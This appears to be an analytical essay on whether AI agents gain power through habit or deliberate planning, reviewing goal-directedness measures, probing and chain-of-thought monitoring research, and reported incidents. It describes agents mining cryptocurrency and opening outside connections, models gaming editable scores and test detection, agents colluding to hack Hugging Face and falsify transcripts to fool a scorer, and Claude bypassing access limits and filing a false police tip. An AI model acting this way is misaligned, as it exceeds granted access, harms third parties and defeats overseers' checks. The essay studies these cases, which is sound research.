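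Kenton and colleagues prove that their method correctly identifies agents and their goals, but the proof assumes that every agent responds to each change in the best possible way and that the experimenter can make all the changes needed. A real agent that wants to finish jobs may misread a notice about failure rates and so appear to act from habit. It may also respond to only some changes, for example by checking the posted failure rate but ignoring the price. Carlsmith's "close enough" standard doesn't settle such cases either, though the causal method at least shows which changes a policy responds to.

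### Adapting by retraining and adapting on the spot

Whether a system adapts depends on where one draws its boundary. A thermostat will not change its behaviour if someone rewires the heater to cool the room, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would do that. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent, but not the thermostat alone. In reinforcement learning, they likewise count the training process as an agent, but generally not the frozen policy it produces, because that policy cannot respond when its actions start to have different effects.

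The spare-machine agent would learn to stop reserving a spare if it were trained, with enough exploration, in a data centre where machines never fail. The agent and its training process together therefore use the spare as a means to reward, but the frozen agent does not. Someone who says the agent reserves machines in order to finish jobs may correctly explain why the habit exists and still mispredict what the agent will do next.

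Language-model agents blur this line because they can adapt while their weights stay fixed. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, distinguish what is stored in a model's weights from what is in its context, the text it is currently processing. Starting a new conversation with nothing carried over removes anything held only in the context. Suppose an agent reads a notice that machines here never fail, and stops reserving spares. In a new conversation without the notice, it reserves them again, unless it has saved a note in a memory file that it reads at the start of every session. Its weights still hold the old tendency, but it adapts within the episode, so it behaves like an agent in Kenton and colleagues' sense.

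Adaptation within an episode is also faster than adaptation through retraining. Developers decide when to retrain a policy, and they can examine the new policy before they release it. Within an episode, an agent can change its method between one refused request and the next.

But this doesn't answer Block, because a large enough table would have a line for each notice about the machines and would switch commands whenever a planner would. Kenton and colleagues' definition counts the table as an agent, because the definition concerns how a system's outputs respond to changes, not how the system produces those outputs.

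### A measure of goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea into a number. They suppose that a system pursues some utility function U, which scores outcomes, and calculate how much better this supposition predicts its actions than random guessing would. Since a system may pursue a goal clumsily, they compare it with a whole family of imaginary agents, from hopeless to perfect. Facing a single choice in situation s, an imaginary agent picks action a with probability

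π_β(a | s) = exp(β × U(a, s)) / Σ_b exp(β × U(b, s)).

The sum runs over all the available actions b, and U(a, s) is the utility that action a brings on average. At β = 0 the imaginary agent chooses at random, and the larger β is, the more reliably it takes the best action. Of all policies that achieve the same average utility, this one is the most random, or has the highest entropy, so it adds no assumption beyond how well the agent does. The score of a real policy π is its maximum entropy goal-directedness:

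MEG_U(π) = max_β E_π[log π_β(a | s) − log(1/n)].

Here n is the number of actions, and E_π is the average over what the real policy does.

Suppose a mouse can see where the cheese is and goes towards it 80% of the time. Let U be 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The best match is the imaginary mouse with β = log 2, which also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The average logarithm of the probabilities it gives to the real mouse's choices is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives log 0.5 = −0.69, so the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions.

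In the data centres where it trained, the habitual agent also scores 0.69 for pursuing reward, because it always takes the better option. The planner gets the same score. Their scores differ if machines never fail in half of the data centres and the agents can tell which half. The planner then reserves only where machines fail, and keeps its score of 0.69. The habitual agent reserves everywhere, which is worth 0.2 more than going without where machines fail and 0.1 less where they don't. The imaginary agent that best predicts this behaviour has a β of about 4.2. It reserves 70% of the time where machines fail and 40% where they don't, so it predicts the habitual agent's choices barely better than guessing would, and the habitual agent's score falls to 0.05.

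An agent that wants machines for their own sake also reserves everywhere and scores 0.05 for pursuing reward. A different test distinguishes it from the habitual agent. Suppose machines fail as in training, and every agent must send one of two commands. The old command works in half of the data centres, and the new one works in the other half. Let U now be 1 if the agent has a spare and 0 if it doesn't.

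| How the agent gains power | Pursuing reward, training data centres only | Pursuing reward, machines never fail in half | Pursuing spares, working command varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| By habit | 0.69 | 0.05 | 0 |
| For its own sake | 0.69 | 0.05 | 0.69 |
| As a means to finishing jobs | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The scores depend on which situations the test includes. If the test used only data centres where machines never fail, the habitual agent would again score 0.69 for pursuing reward, even though it picks the worse option every time. MacDermott and colleagues' measure counts reliable failure as just as hard to achieve by accident as reliable success, so it gives both the same score, although they mention that scores for failure could be made negative.

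The score also depends on which goal is tested. Any fixed policy gets the highest score for "wanting" to perform its own actions, so MacDermott and colleagues advise against measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes. Where only one command exists, having a spare is almost the same as sending that command, so the habitual agent scores as if it wanted spares. Reaching an easy goal is also weak evidence of pursuing it. If nine commands out of ten deliver a machine, an agent that always ends up with one scores at most log 10 − log 9, or about 0.11, for pursuing machines. If only one of the ten delivers a machine, it scores 2.30.

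MacDermott and colleagues also prove that a means can be indistinguishable from an end. Suppose that machines in a data centre fail at a fixed rate, and that the agent's choice affects the job only through whether it has a spare. Then the agent must appear at least as goal-directed towards spares as towards finished jobs. This bears on gwern's objection that intrinsic and instrumental drives are effectively the same. An observer in this data centre could tell them apart only if something broke the connection between spares and jobs.

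### Making the gained resource useless

Researchers can make an outcome worthless, as in the devaluation experiments with rats, or change the link between the action and the outcome, as *Navigation through the complex world* (2023) explains. With an AI agent, they can make the gained resource useless or block the usual way of getting it.

Arghal and colleagues tested whether a model would pick up a key, a modest form of access, even when the key was useless. GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, had to cross a grid to a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model picked up the key in all 100 runs. When the door was removed and the key did nothing, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its moves off the shortest path were towards the key. In a third version, two equally short paths led to the goal and a useless key lay on one of them. The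 model collected the key in 67% of runs, whereas an agent with no preference for the key or for either direction would collect it in about half.

The drop from 100% to 17% fits an agent that mostly wants keys for opening doors. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the remaining 17% reflects an association from training, since keys often mean progress in games. Some of it may be accidental, because the model picked up the key automatically whenever it stepped on that square. For the rest, the test cannot distinguish a habit of approaching keys from a slight liking for them, because the experimenters never changed how the model could get one.

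Experiments of this kind are harder to interpret with language models than with rats, because a model's training text includes descriptions of such experiments and of what sensible people do with useless things. The model may therefore reproduce the expected response. Schulz and Scheuber examined 43 studies that described machines in psychiatric terms or induced comparable states in them, and found that none had ruled out this explanation. They propose asking independent models to forecast the result beforehand. If the forecasts match the result, the experiment does not distinguish a real change in the model from an extrapolation of its training text.

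They also stress the difference between telling a machine something and letting it experience the consequences. In one experiment, people learned to fear a face by receiving shocks, by watching someone else receive them, or by being told about them. All of them reacted to the face when they could see it clearly, but when it appeared too briefly to notice, those who had only been told about the shocks no longer reacted. By analogy, experimenters could tell one copy of an agent that machines never fail, let an identical copy learn this over a thousand jobs, and compare both with a third copy given neither the statement nor the jobs.

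However, carrying on after a goal has lost its point does not prove habit, since people do it too. In an earlier experiment of this sort, players filled a fishing net with animals and could switch to a different goal when better offers came up. People stuck with their goal long after switching would have been the better choice. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) repeats the experiment with language models, with 40 runs for each model. Most models differed from people in how long they persisted, though Gemini 2.5 Pro came close.

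One test is to give an agent no task, so that it has no use for resources as a means to completing one. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) ran agents this way, and in 18 runs none tried to outlast its session or asked for more capabilities. This is evidence against a strong desire for power in those models, but it is little evidence against a weak one. If agents did such things in one run out of ten, there would still be a 15% chance of seeing none in 18 runs. The models are also more than a year old.

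### Blocking the usual route

An agent with the goal of getting a machine should look for another way when the usual command fails. In Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues' office tasks, agents took shortcuts far more often when the official procedure was impossible to complete, a change of method that a single fixed routine could not have produced.

Other experiments found much less flexible behaviour. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) had three language models look for a goal on a 5-by-5 map. The models could see only the neighbouring squares but had a record of everything seen so far. They often went back and forth between the same two moves, even after the map had shown that a different move was better. This happened in 81% of runs with the smallest model, Qwen2.5-7B, and in 42% and 33% of runs with two larger ones. The behaviour resembles that of the habitual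 agent that keeps sending a command that no longer works, although all three models had been told what their goal was.

A poor result can thus reflect a failure to use an ability and not a lack of it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness with this in mind:

GD = (actual result − random result) / (best result with the agent's abilities − random result).

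Suppose an agent has to build a tall tower. Random choices give 15 cm on average, full use of its abilities would give 18 cm, and the agent manages 17 cm. Its goal-directedness is 2/3, because it gained 2 of the 3 cm that its abilities could add to the random result. Everitt and colleagues estimated each model's abilities by testing the parts of a task separately, such as asking only for the height of one block. They tested eight models, running each combination of task and number of blocks 30 times. Most models were not fully goal-directed. All of them measured blocks less often when the measurements were part of a larger task, and then often built the wrong tower. Urging a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat.

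In a separate test, the tower collapsed when it reached a certain height, and the model could give up or start again. Except for the Gemini models, models that had scored higher on the main measure tended to rebuild more. But this persistence may be mechanical. Everitt and colleagues note that models sometimes got stuck repeating the same measurement, so counting measurements could not distinguish habit from deliberate effort. They also tested only goals stated in the prompt, so an agent could score zero for stacking blocks because it gave priority to another goal.

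### Looking for a representation that drives behaviour

When an agent acts badly, its internal activity may show whether it had the wrong goal or the wrong picture of the world. Arghal and colleagues compared the grid model's moves with the map their probe recovered from its internal activity. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right on the recovered map. In those cases, the model seems to have been heading for the goal with an imprecise idea of where things were.

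Arghal and colleagues also found traces of plans. Before the model wrote out its reasoning, a decoder could predict its next five moves exactly in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for guessing. After the reasoning, the next single move became easier to predict, but longer sequences became harder. The researchers also tried to change the model's choice by replacing parts of its activity, which worked only when they did it in every layer of the network at once. The experiments were preliminary, and they leave open whether the map and the plans that the probes recovered produced the moves.

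Luo and colleagues' results are a stronger warning, because their models often chose a worse action even though the network contained information about the better one. The researchers trained linear probes to read from the network how good each available action was. On the map, the probe ranked the best action first while the model chose a worse one in 34% to 58% of situations, depending on the model. The reverse happened in less than 2%. In a simulated web shop, the probe was right and the model wrong in 40% to 44% of cases.

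Pushing the activity in the direction the probe had identified had little consistent effect. Luo and colleagues had more success when they recorded how the activity changed as an action became better or worse, for instance because a square was blocked instead of free, and then added that change to the network's activity. In the web shop, this raised the larger Qwen model's average score from 0.358 to 0.452. The pattern that researchers can best use to read a value may therefore differ from the pattern through which that value affects the network's actions.

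Neither experiment looked for a representation of power, but both suggest how such a search could go wrong. A probe might show that an agent's internal activity distinguishes actions that bring more computing power from actions that don't. But a probe would probably find the same distinction in any model that has learned how data centres work, even one without a goal of gaining computing power. To test for a goal, researchers would have to change the activity so that it represents a spare as already present, and then see whether the agent stops reserving one.

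Even that would not be enough, because a representation can trigger a habit. An agent might reserve a machine whenever its network represents that there is no spare, as a driver brakes at a red light without thinking about collisions. To show that the agent acts in order to get the machine, researchers would also have to change what the network predicts a command will do. If the network now predicts that a different command will bring the machine, an agent that has the goal of getting machines should switch to that command, and an agent with a triggered habit should not.

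### What written reasoning can and cannot show

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. Reading it seems the easiest way to find out why an agent reserved a machine. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) recommended monitoring this text for signs that a model intends to misbehave, but warned that the method misses some misbehaviour and may not last. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) argued that monitoring the chain of thought can be far more effective than monitoring only a model's actions and outputs.

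Written reasoning is the best evidence when the model could not manage the task without it. If an agent has to work out step by step which of twelve accounts still has unused credits, those steps help produce its action, and anyone can read them. Reserving a spare machine at the start of a job takes no such reasoning, so a sentence like "I'll take a second machine in case this one fails" may be the reason for the reservation, or it may accompany a habit that would have run without it. To test this, a researcher can replace the sentence with "The machines here never fail." If the agent still reserves a spare, the original sentence probably had little influence.

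Another approach is to score the model's actions and ignore its explanation. In *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents* (2026), models answer with one of six action codes, and the experimenters fix the correct code beforehand without showing it to the model. The score depends on whether the action changes when the decisive fact changes and stays the same when something irrelevant changes.

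Missing reasoning is harder to interpret than suspicious reasoning. An agent that gains machines without ever writing about them may be acting from habit, or it may have planned without writing the plan down. The argument that a complicated plan would have to appear in the text is weaker now than it was in 2025. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK AI Security Institute, found that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, reports from the institute's findings that recent models solve harder problems without written working and are better at leaving out specified content when explicitly told to. This shows that the models can control what they write, but it doesn't measure how often they do so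 unasked.

OpenAI's researchers expect the trend to continue. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links better pretraining, and some changes in network design, to better reasoning without written steps. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over what it writes in those steps. A log that doesn't mention power is therefore weaker evidence than it was a year earlier that a model is acting from habit rather than pursuing a goal.

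### One reward for two motives

All these tests examine an agent after training. They matter because, as Turner pointed out, rewarding an agent for gaining power may strengthen either a wish to complete the user's task or a wish to have power. Developers can't avoid this problem by never rewarding such actions, because users often want an agent to acquire things for them.

An agent's behavior in training can be poor evidence of its motive, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a developer thinks an agent is equally likely to reserve machines for the sake of its jobs or because it wants them for itself. If either motive would lead to a reservation every time in training, the odds are still even after a million reservations. Now suppose that where machines never fail, an agent that wants machines reserves one for 90% of jobs, and an agent that cares about the jobs does so by mistake for 10%.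 A single reservation there moves the odds to nine to one that the agent wants machines for itself.

The developer could add such data centres to the training. Going without a spare is rewarded there, which favours caring about the job over wanting machines. But it equally favours a more elaborate habit of reserving a spare only where the posted failure rate is high. And if spares are free in some of these data centres, taking one there doesn't affect the reward, so a desire for machines could survive there. Turner's remedy, feedback that also depends on the network's internal activity, would require developers to identify the motive that drives the action. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, the values a probe could detect were often not the ones the model acted on.

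## Compute, money and access gained without instruction

Researchers can seldom run such tests on a system that has already gained power nobody wanted it to have. They must rely on records made at the time, such as a game score, a burst of firewall alerts or the reasoning an agent wrote before it acted. How much they can learn about the system's motive depends on those records and on whether anyone knows what training rewarded.

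### Two early results from games

In OpenAI's 2019 hide-and-seek experiment, the hiders gained control of blocks and ramps, although training rewarded them only for staying out of sight. The game scores are equally consistent with the hiders following a habit or a plan. OpenAI could have tested which it was by freezing the hiders' weights and matching them against seekers that could not climb. Hiders following a habit would have kept locking ramps away even though the ramps were no longer a threat.

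The 2023 MACHIAVELLI benchmark measures the power a player gains in 134 text-based adventure games with more than 572,000 scenes in total. In each scene, the player picks an action from a list. Labels record how many points each action earns and whether it involves deception, theft, killing or a gain in power. The benchmark counts physical energy, money, effects on other characters' well-being, and social influence as power, and adds them up over a whole playthrough.

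Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, trained agents on ten of the games and rewarded them only for game points. The agents used a similar learning method to the spare-machine agent, except that a neural network estimated the value of each action from the text. Mujtaba and colleagues compared them with a player that chose actions at random, and set that player's scores for power and for ethical violations to 100. They also tested agents trained with a penalty on the value of actions that a separate program judged harmful or power-seeking.

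| Player | Game points | Power | Money | Ethical violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 11.98 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained for points | 29.67 | 163.67 | 150.93 | 162.05 |
| Trained for points, with a penalty for harm | 27.65 | 106.31 | 112.67 | 105.70 |
| Language model given a list of targets | 12.84 | 100.96 | 102.84 | 103.58 |

Training for points alone raised power by almost two thirds. The agents trained with the penalty kept 89% of the extra points but only a tenth of the extra power, so most of the extra power wasn't necessary for the points. It came with the strategies that training found when there was no penalty. Part of the rise may reflect longer games, since a player that survives longer has more time to add to every total, but the penalised agents earned nearly as many points and presumably got about as far. The results for the language model, Llama 2 7B, are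 weak evidence about power because it hardly played better than chance.

Of the cases here, these agents come closest to gaining power by habit, because their learning method gives them an estimate of each action's value but no model of the game to plan with. But Mujtaba and colleagues did not test whether an agent keeps collecting money after money stops leading to points.

### The mining incident during ROME's development

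A team at the Chinese company Alibaba built ROME, an open-source agent for programming and similar work, on a Qwen3 language model. *Let It Flow* (2025), the technical report on ROME, briefly describes an unexpected incident. Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the team's training servers. Some were attempts to reach parts of the internal network, and some of the traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining, which earns digital money through large amounts of calculation.

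The team first suspected a faulty setting or a break-in from outside, but the alerts recurred at irregular intervals across several runs. The team compared the times of the alerts with its own records and found that the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which an agent was using tools and running code. According to the logs, the agent itself had started the steps that led to the traffic. In one instance, it opened a remote-access channel to a computer outside the company's network. It also mined cryptocurrency on graphics processors that the team had set aside for training.

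The agent thus gained computing capacity, an outside connection and possibly money, although the report doesn't mention any proceeds. As far as the report describes it, reinforcement learning rewarded the agent for its work on assigned tasks, which the team judged by running tests that the agent could not see while it worked. The team had collected about 60,000 candidate tasks and kept roughly 2,000 of moderate difficulty. According to the team, no prompt asked for mining or an outside connection, and the tasks did not require either.

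If mining did nothing for the tasks, it isn't obvious why training would strengthen it. The team started from REINFORCE, an old method that applies the reward for a whole attempt to every step in it. Suppose an agent mines in 10 of 1,000 attempts and succeeds half the time, whether or not it mines. The reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Because mining has a probability of 1%, each of the 5 successes that include it strengthens it by 0.99 units, and each of the 495 successes without it weakens it by 0.01. The two effects cancel, since 5 × 0.99 = 495 × 0.01.

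A useless action therefore gains nothing on average, but it can gain by luck. If 8 of the 10 mining attempts succeed, the gain is 7.92 and the loss is still 4.95, so mining becomes more common. A useless action could also gain steadily if the attempts that include it succeed more often for some other reason. For instance, an agent that explores more may both solve more tasks and stray further from them. The ROME team refined REINFORCE to credit shorter stretches of work, each ending in a tool call. That should make such accidents rarer, provided it credits the right stretches.

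### Two readings of "instrumental side effects"

The team calls the events "instrumental side effects of autonomous tool use". The phrase is odd because an instrumental action is a means to an end, while a side effect is unintended. If "instrumental" has its usual sense in writing about AI risk, the agent mined because money or computing power would serve some goal. If it refers only to the use of tools, the phrase describes a by-product of training an agent to use them and implies no goal.

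*The first confirmed instance of an LLM going rogue for instrumental reasons*, a forum post that brought the incident to wider attention, takes the first reading, claiming that the model had concluded that money would help it complete its task. A commenter correctly objected that the technical report mentions no such conclusion. The team's statement that the tasks did not require mining also makes the first reading harder to defend. It could still be right if the agent wrongly expected money to help, or if, as one commenter proposed, it had drifted during a long task to some other goal that money would serve. Another commenter imagined that the model might simply have taken a liking to cryptocurrency, which would be gaining power for its own sake, or something near it.

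### Rival explanations and missing records

Other commenters doubted that the agent was responsible. A betting market on the incident listed several alternatives, including that an outsider had planted instructions in text the agent read, that an employee had used the agent to mine, and that the team had made the story up. The post's author could not imagine competent researchers overlooking the first two in their own logs, but another reader thought this was possible. The market's price is poor evidence either way, because the bet pays out in favour of the team's story if nothing new emerges by 2028. Someone therefore opened a second market that requires positive evidence. Readers also argued over a detection program that had judged the passage about the incident to be AI-written, but AI writing would not show that the incident was invented, since a language model can also help to describe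 real events.

It is also uncertain which model did the mining. The team writes that the behaviour arose during reinforcement learning, which points to ROME. But the account appears in the part of the report about preparing data, and begins with the team running tasks to collect examples of agents at work. Stronger models, including Claude and a large Qwen model, produced many of the examples from which ROME learned. A commenter inferred that one of these stronger models might have done the mining, in which case the incident would provide little evidence about what ROME's training had rewarded.

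The least alarming explanation comes from a follow-up message that a commenter attributed to Alibaba. According to the quoted text, the team had asked a model to investigate unusually high processor use on a server, and the model "decided to simulate a cryptocurrency miner" to create a suspicious process to examine. If so, the model ran the miner for a security exercise and not to make money, though it still used processors that nobody had offered it for that purpose. The quoted text doesn't explain the outside connection or why violations recurred in several runs.

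The published account contains none of the alerts or logs that it describes. Nor does it give the number of episodes or the results of the statistical analysis that the team carried out afterwards. A few of these records would narrow the possibilities considerably:

- The rewards of the episodes with mining, compared with similar episodes without it, would show whether training could have strengthened it.
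- The frequency of mining over the course of training would show whether training did.
- The agent's written reasoning might show what it expected to gain.
- The destination of any money would help to distinguish a prop, or an employee's scheme, from an attempt to build up funds.

So far, the incident is not evidence of either a habit or a plan. If the team's account is accurate, the incident can be called power-seeking in Turner and colleagues' sense, which depends only on what an action makes possible. Whether it meets Carlsmith's definition is unclear, because no published record links the mining to an objective.

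### Power-related answers over the course of training

*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tracks how another model's behaviour changed during training, though only through its written answers. The model is OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open language model whose developers released copies from many stages of training, called checkpoints. It learned first by imitating example answers (supervised training), then from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally through reinforcement learning in which a program checks whether an answer is correct, as in mathematics or coding.

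Alparslan and colleagues gave 16 checkpoints the same 76 tasks on evading shutdown, hacking, self-copying, hiding unwanted behaviour, pretending to share people's values, and deception. Only some of these tasks concern power directly. GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 1 for these kinds of reasoning, and answers scoring at least 0.5 counted as showing it.

| Stage of training | Answers that counted, out of 76 | Share |
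|---|---|---|
| After supervised training | 19 | 25.0% |
| After learning from pairs of answers | 29 | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 175 | 26 | 34.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 35 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 17 | 22.4% |
| Final model | 9 | 11.8% |

The share ended at less than half its starting level. It should have kept rising if reward for correct answers had steadily taught the model to value power. In a preliminary comparison of the two endpoints, the share for a larger version of the model, with 32 billion parameters, was also lower at the end (22.4%) than at the start (35.5%). Most of the early rise happened before reinforcement learning began. The peak at step 200 was only six answers above the level when reinforcement learning began, and nine above the level at step 175, so it may be partly noise.

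The labels are not very reliable. Gemini 2.0 Flash judged the same answers as GPT-4o, and the two agreed on 68.75% of labels on average. At step 200 they agreed on 42 of 76, while always answering "no" would have matched GPT-4o on 41. For the final model they agreed on 67 of 76, but always answering "no" would have matched GPT-4o just as often, because GPT-4o answered "yes" only nine times. The higher agreement therefore does little to confirm those nine "yes" labels.

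Alparslan and colleagues also checked whether harmful wording in the tasks could explain the pattern, but the difference between the first and last checkpoints remained unchanged after they removed the wording's measurable influence. Another possible cause is the limit of 1,024 tokens (short pieces of text) on each answer. If later checkpoints reason longer, more of their answers may have been cut off before the relevant part.

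The model gained no compute, money or access in this study, since it only wrote about shutdown, hacking and copies. Alparslan and colleagues stress that a positive score does not show that the model has a matching goal. They suggest that this kind of training may narrow a model's behaviour to the patterns of reasoning that earn reward, without any general pressure towards power. Turner's account suggests much the same, because extra machines don't help anyone prove a theorem, and reward can strengthen only what came before it. Extra machines could help an agent that learns by running software for days, so reward could strengthen a habit of acquiring them.

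### Training environments with loopholes

*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, a study from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, examined training that accidentally rewards misbehaviour. "Capability-seeking" in the title refers to training that aims to make models more capable, not to models that seek capabilities. The researchers built four environments, each with a loophole, and trained language models in them without telling the models to exploit the loopholes.

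The models often learned to exploit the loopholes anyway. In one environment they behaved safely only in situations that looked like tests. In another they called their answers correct more often than was justified, and in a third they copied text to raise an automatic score. In the last environment they learned to change the score itself, which was stored where they could edit it. Ordinary measures of performance sometimes stayed level or improved meanwhile, so a developer who watched only those would have noticed nothing wrong.

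Only the editable score resembles a gain in power, because control over one's own score is a form of access that could serve many purposes if people or programs act on the score. The other loopholes brought little besides reward. In all four environments the exploit led directly to reward, so reinforcement is enough to explain the behavior without assuming a plan. The exploits carried over to other situations, but only in limited ways, which suggests that the AI learned something broader than a single fixed routine and much narrower than a general aim of getting reward by any means.

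Models that had learned an exploit could also pass it on to other models trained on their answers. In the ROME incident, a teacher model's habit of straying from its task could have reached a student the same way if the team's filters missed the examples. In several cases, exploits were harder to remove from models that had learned them through reinforcement than from models that had copied them. A developer who finds an unwanted habit may therefore need to know how the model acquired it before choosing how to train it out.

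### The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face

The fullest record of agents gaining access concerns an attack in July 2026 on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a hacking test in which each had to break into a practice program through one particular weakness and retrieve a piece of data as proof. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, draws on about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents sent one another.

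OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through a software store they all used. Most of the agents that looked for a way to cheat had a task with no solution. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the practice programs cannot be broken into in the required way. Over the next few days, the agents as a group gained working login details for Hugging Face, the ability to run programs on its servers, administrator rights over the software store, and broader internet access through computing space rented by a customer of another company. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

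The agents mainly wanted to know how the test would score them. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to produce the proof for any task without breaking in. But they had concluded from a published description of the test that a scorer would read their transcripts and fail anyone who had obtained the proof in the wrong way. They hoped that Hugging Face's servers held information about this scorer. METR analyzed 100 agents that joined at the busiest hour and found that 97 were interested in the scorer, 89 in solutions or other agents' transcripts, and 66 more broadly in shared infrastructure or login details. An agent could have several motives, and METR did not have time to check the classifications carefully.

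OpenAI ran no such check on the transcripts, so the agents' great effort to get past it was unnecessary. According to METR, they could have passed by submitting the proof they already had.

### Planning and joining in

Much of this behaviour meets the test that Levinstein and Rushing borrow from William James, which is pursuing a fixed end by varying means. The agents tried to replace the practice programs, falsify their own transcripts and interfere with the scoring, and when one approach stalled they moved to another. One agent coordinated hundreds of others and assigned them work. The agents also invented tools as they needed them, such as personal mailboxes. After one agent impersonated another by mistake, they introduced signatures that proved who had written a message. Fallback routines learned in training probably could not have covered all of this.

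A smaller episode is better evidence that the agents weighed consequences. One agent had prepared an experiment that would have run while its work was being scored and might have given the other agents more information about the scorer. Shortly before finishing, the agent estimated that the experiment would help in fewer than 5% of cases and might pose a risk of more than 20% to its own task. It then removed the experiment, which an agent acting only out of a habit of gathering information would not have done.

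Other agents seem to have deliberated much less. Of 533 agents that had been active on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% soon joined it. METR found that they often had no clear idea how the attack would help, only a broad hope of finding something interesting to share. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Very few refused, and none tried to alert a person.

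Some agents also volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own runs because the results might help the others, which is hard to explain if they were simply aiming for a high score. A researcher told METR that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases. If reward had strengthened a tendency to accept work from other agents, that could explain why so many joined without asking what they would gain. According to OpenAI's presentation on the incident, agents used unapproved message boards during training in May, two months before the attack. These agents may therefore have started with a habit of looking for such boards and formed their plans after finding one. METR's remit did not include how training produced the behaviour, so this remains a guess.

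The end of the attack was also something like an accidental devaluation test. On 12 July, activity against Hugging Face dropped sharply, which METR attributes partly to the agents finding nothing useful about the scorer. Agents that wanted access as a means would behave this way. But many of the agents, including all the main coordinators that METR identified, stopped running at about the same time, so the drop might have happened anyway. The next day, the remaining agents returned to the software store and obtained administrator rights. METR could not tell what they used those rights for, if anything.

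The published evidence has weaknesses. METR's three investigators had six days at OpenAI, too few to read the more than 1,000 very long transcripts, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5% of the attackers also ran on that model, and METR found that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents whose transcripts it read. The other 95% or so ran on a research model that OpenAI describes as highly persistent and that METR had no chance to question. OpenAI also limited how much of the agents' reasoning METR could quote. These weaknesses affect the counts of motives more than the main finding, since the agents' messages and actions show the coordination directly.

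The record shows that at least some of the agents were following a plan. They represented what login details and administrator rights would allow them to do, and sought them for that reason, against the intentions of the people who ran the test. This comes close to misaligned power-seeking as Carlsmith defines it, although the agents' main aim was to pass a test and they would have had no use for most of the power afterwards.

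### Smaller workarounds by Claude

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes much milder behaviour by its model Claude and groups the cases into four categories. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found so far had minimal real-world impact.

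Three of the categories involve gains in access, which take different forms and are mostly small. A model can also do something seriously wrong without gaining power. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) describes a case in which Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a tip about a homicide, writing that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description. It left the fields for a name and contact details empty. The tip was false and potentially harmful, but it brought the model no money, access or influence that it could use for anything else.

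Outsiders cannot easily judge whether the other cases show habit or planning. Anthropic withheld the organisations' names and some details of each case, both to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems and at the organisations' request. An agent that tries a link-shortening service when a page is blocked has adapted to an obstacle, but the trick is common, and a model could have learned it as a routine. Anthropic could find out by giving Claude a task that it can finish without the blocked page and checking whether it still bypasses the block.

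The company did change one condition in a more serious case. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of earlier incidents in which Claude models had taken hostile actions against real systems during hacking exercises. Its researchers edited one transcript to give Claude Mythos 5 stronger signs that the systems were real. The model acknowledged that real harm had become more likely, and attacked anyway. This looks like a persistent habit, but a planner that cared mainly about completing the exercise would also have carried on, because the edit made the attack more harmful but no less useful for the exercise. Anthropic found that the models never strayed from trying to solve the exercises and never tried to coordinate with other agents or hide evidence. In all these respects, the incidents differed from the attack on Hugging Face.

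IANS reports that Anthropic has since restricted some kinds of internet access during testing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* also describes a program that watches for attempts to escape a test environment, blocks them and alerts a person. A review of recent internal tests found no case of a model breaking out of Anthropic's standard test environment to reach off-limits outside resources, but models had used various openings left by faulty settings. Using an opening takes less planning than making one, and an agent with a habit of trying whatever is within reach will find such openings without looking for power.

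## Influence gained by pleasing users

A chatbot may also gain influence over its users through sycophancy, by telling them what they want to hear. In a 2023 interview, Victoria Krakovna said sycophancy could be considered a form of power-seeking, since a model builds influence with users by agreeing with their views. But she called this debatable, and thought the behaviour was probably "a heuristic that is just somehow reinforced", without any intention behind it. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) quotes the remark in a footnote.

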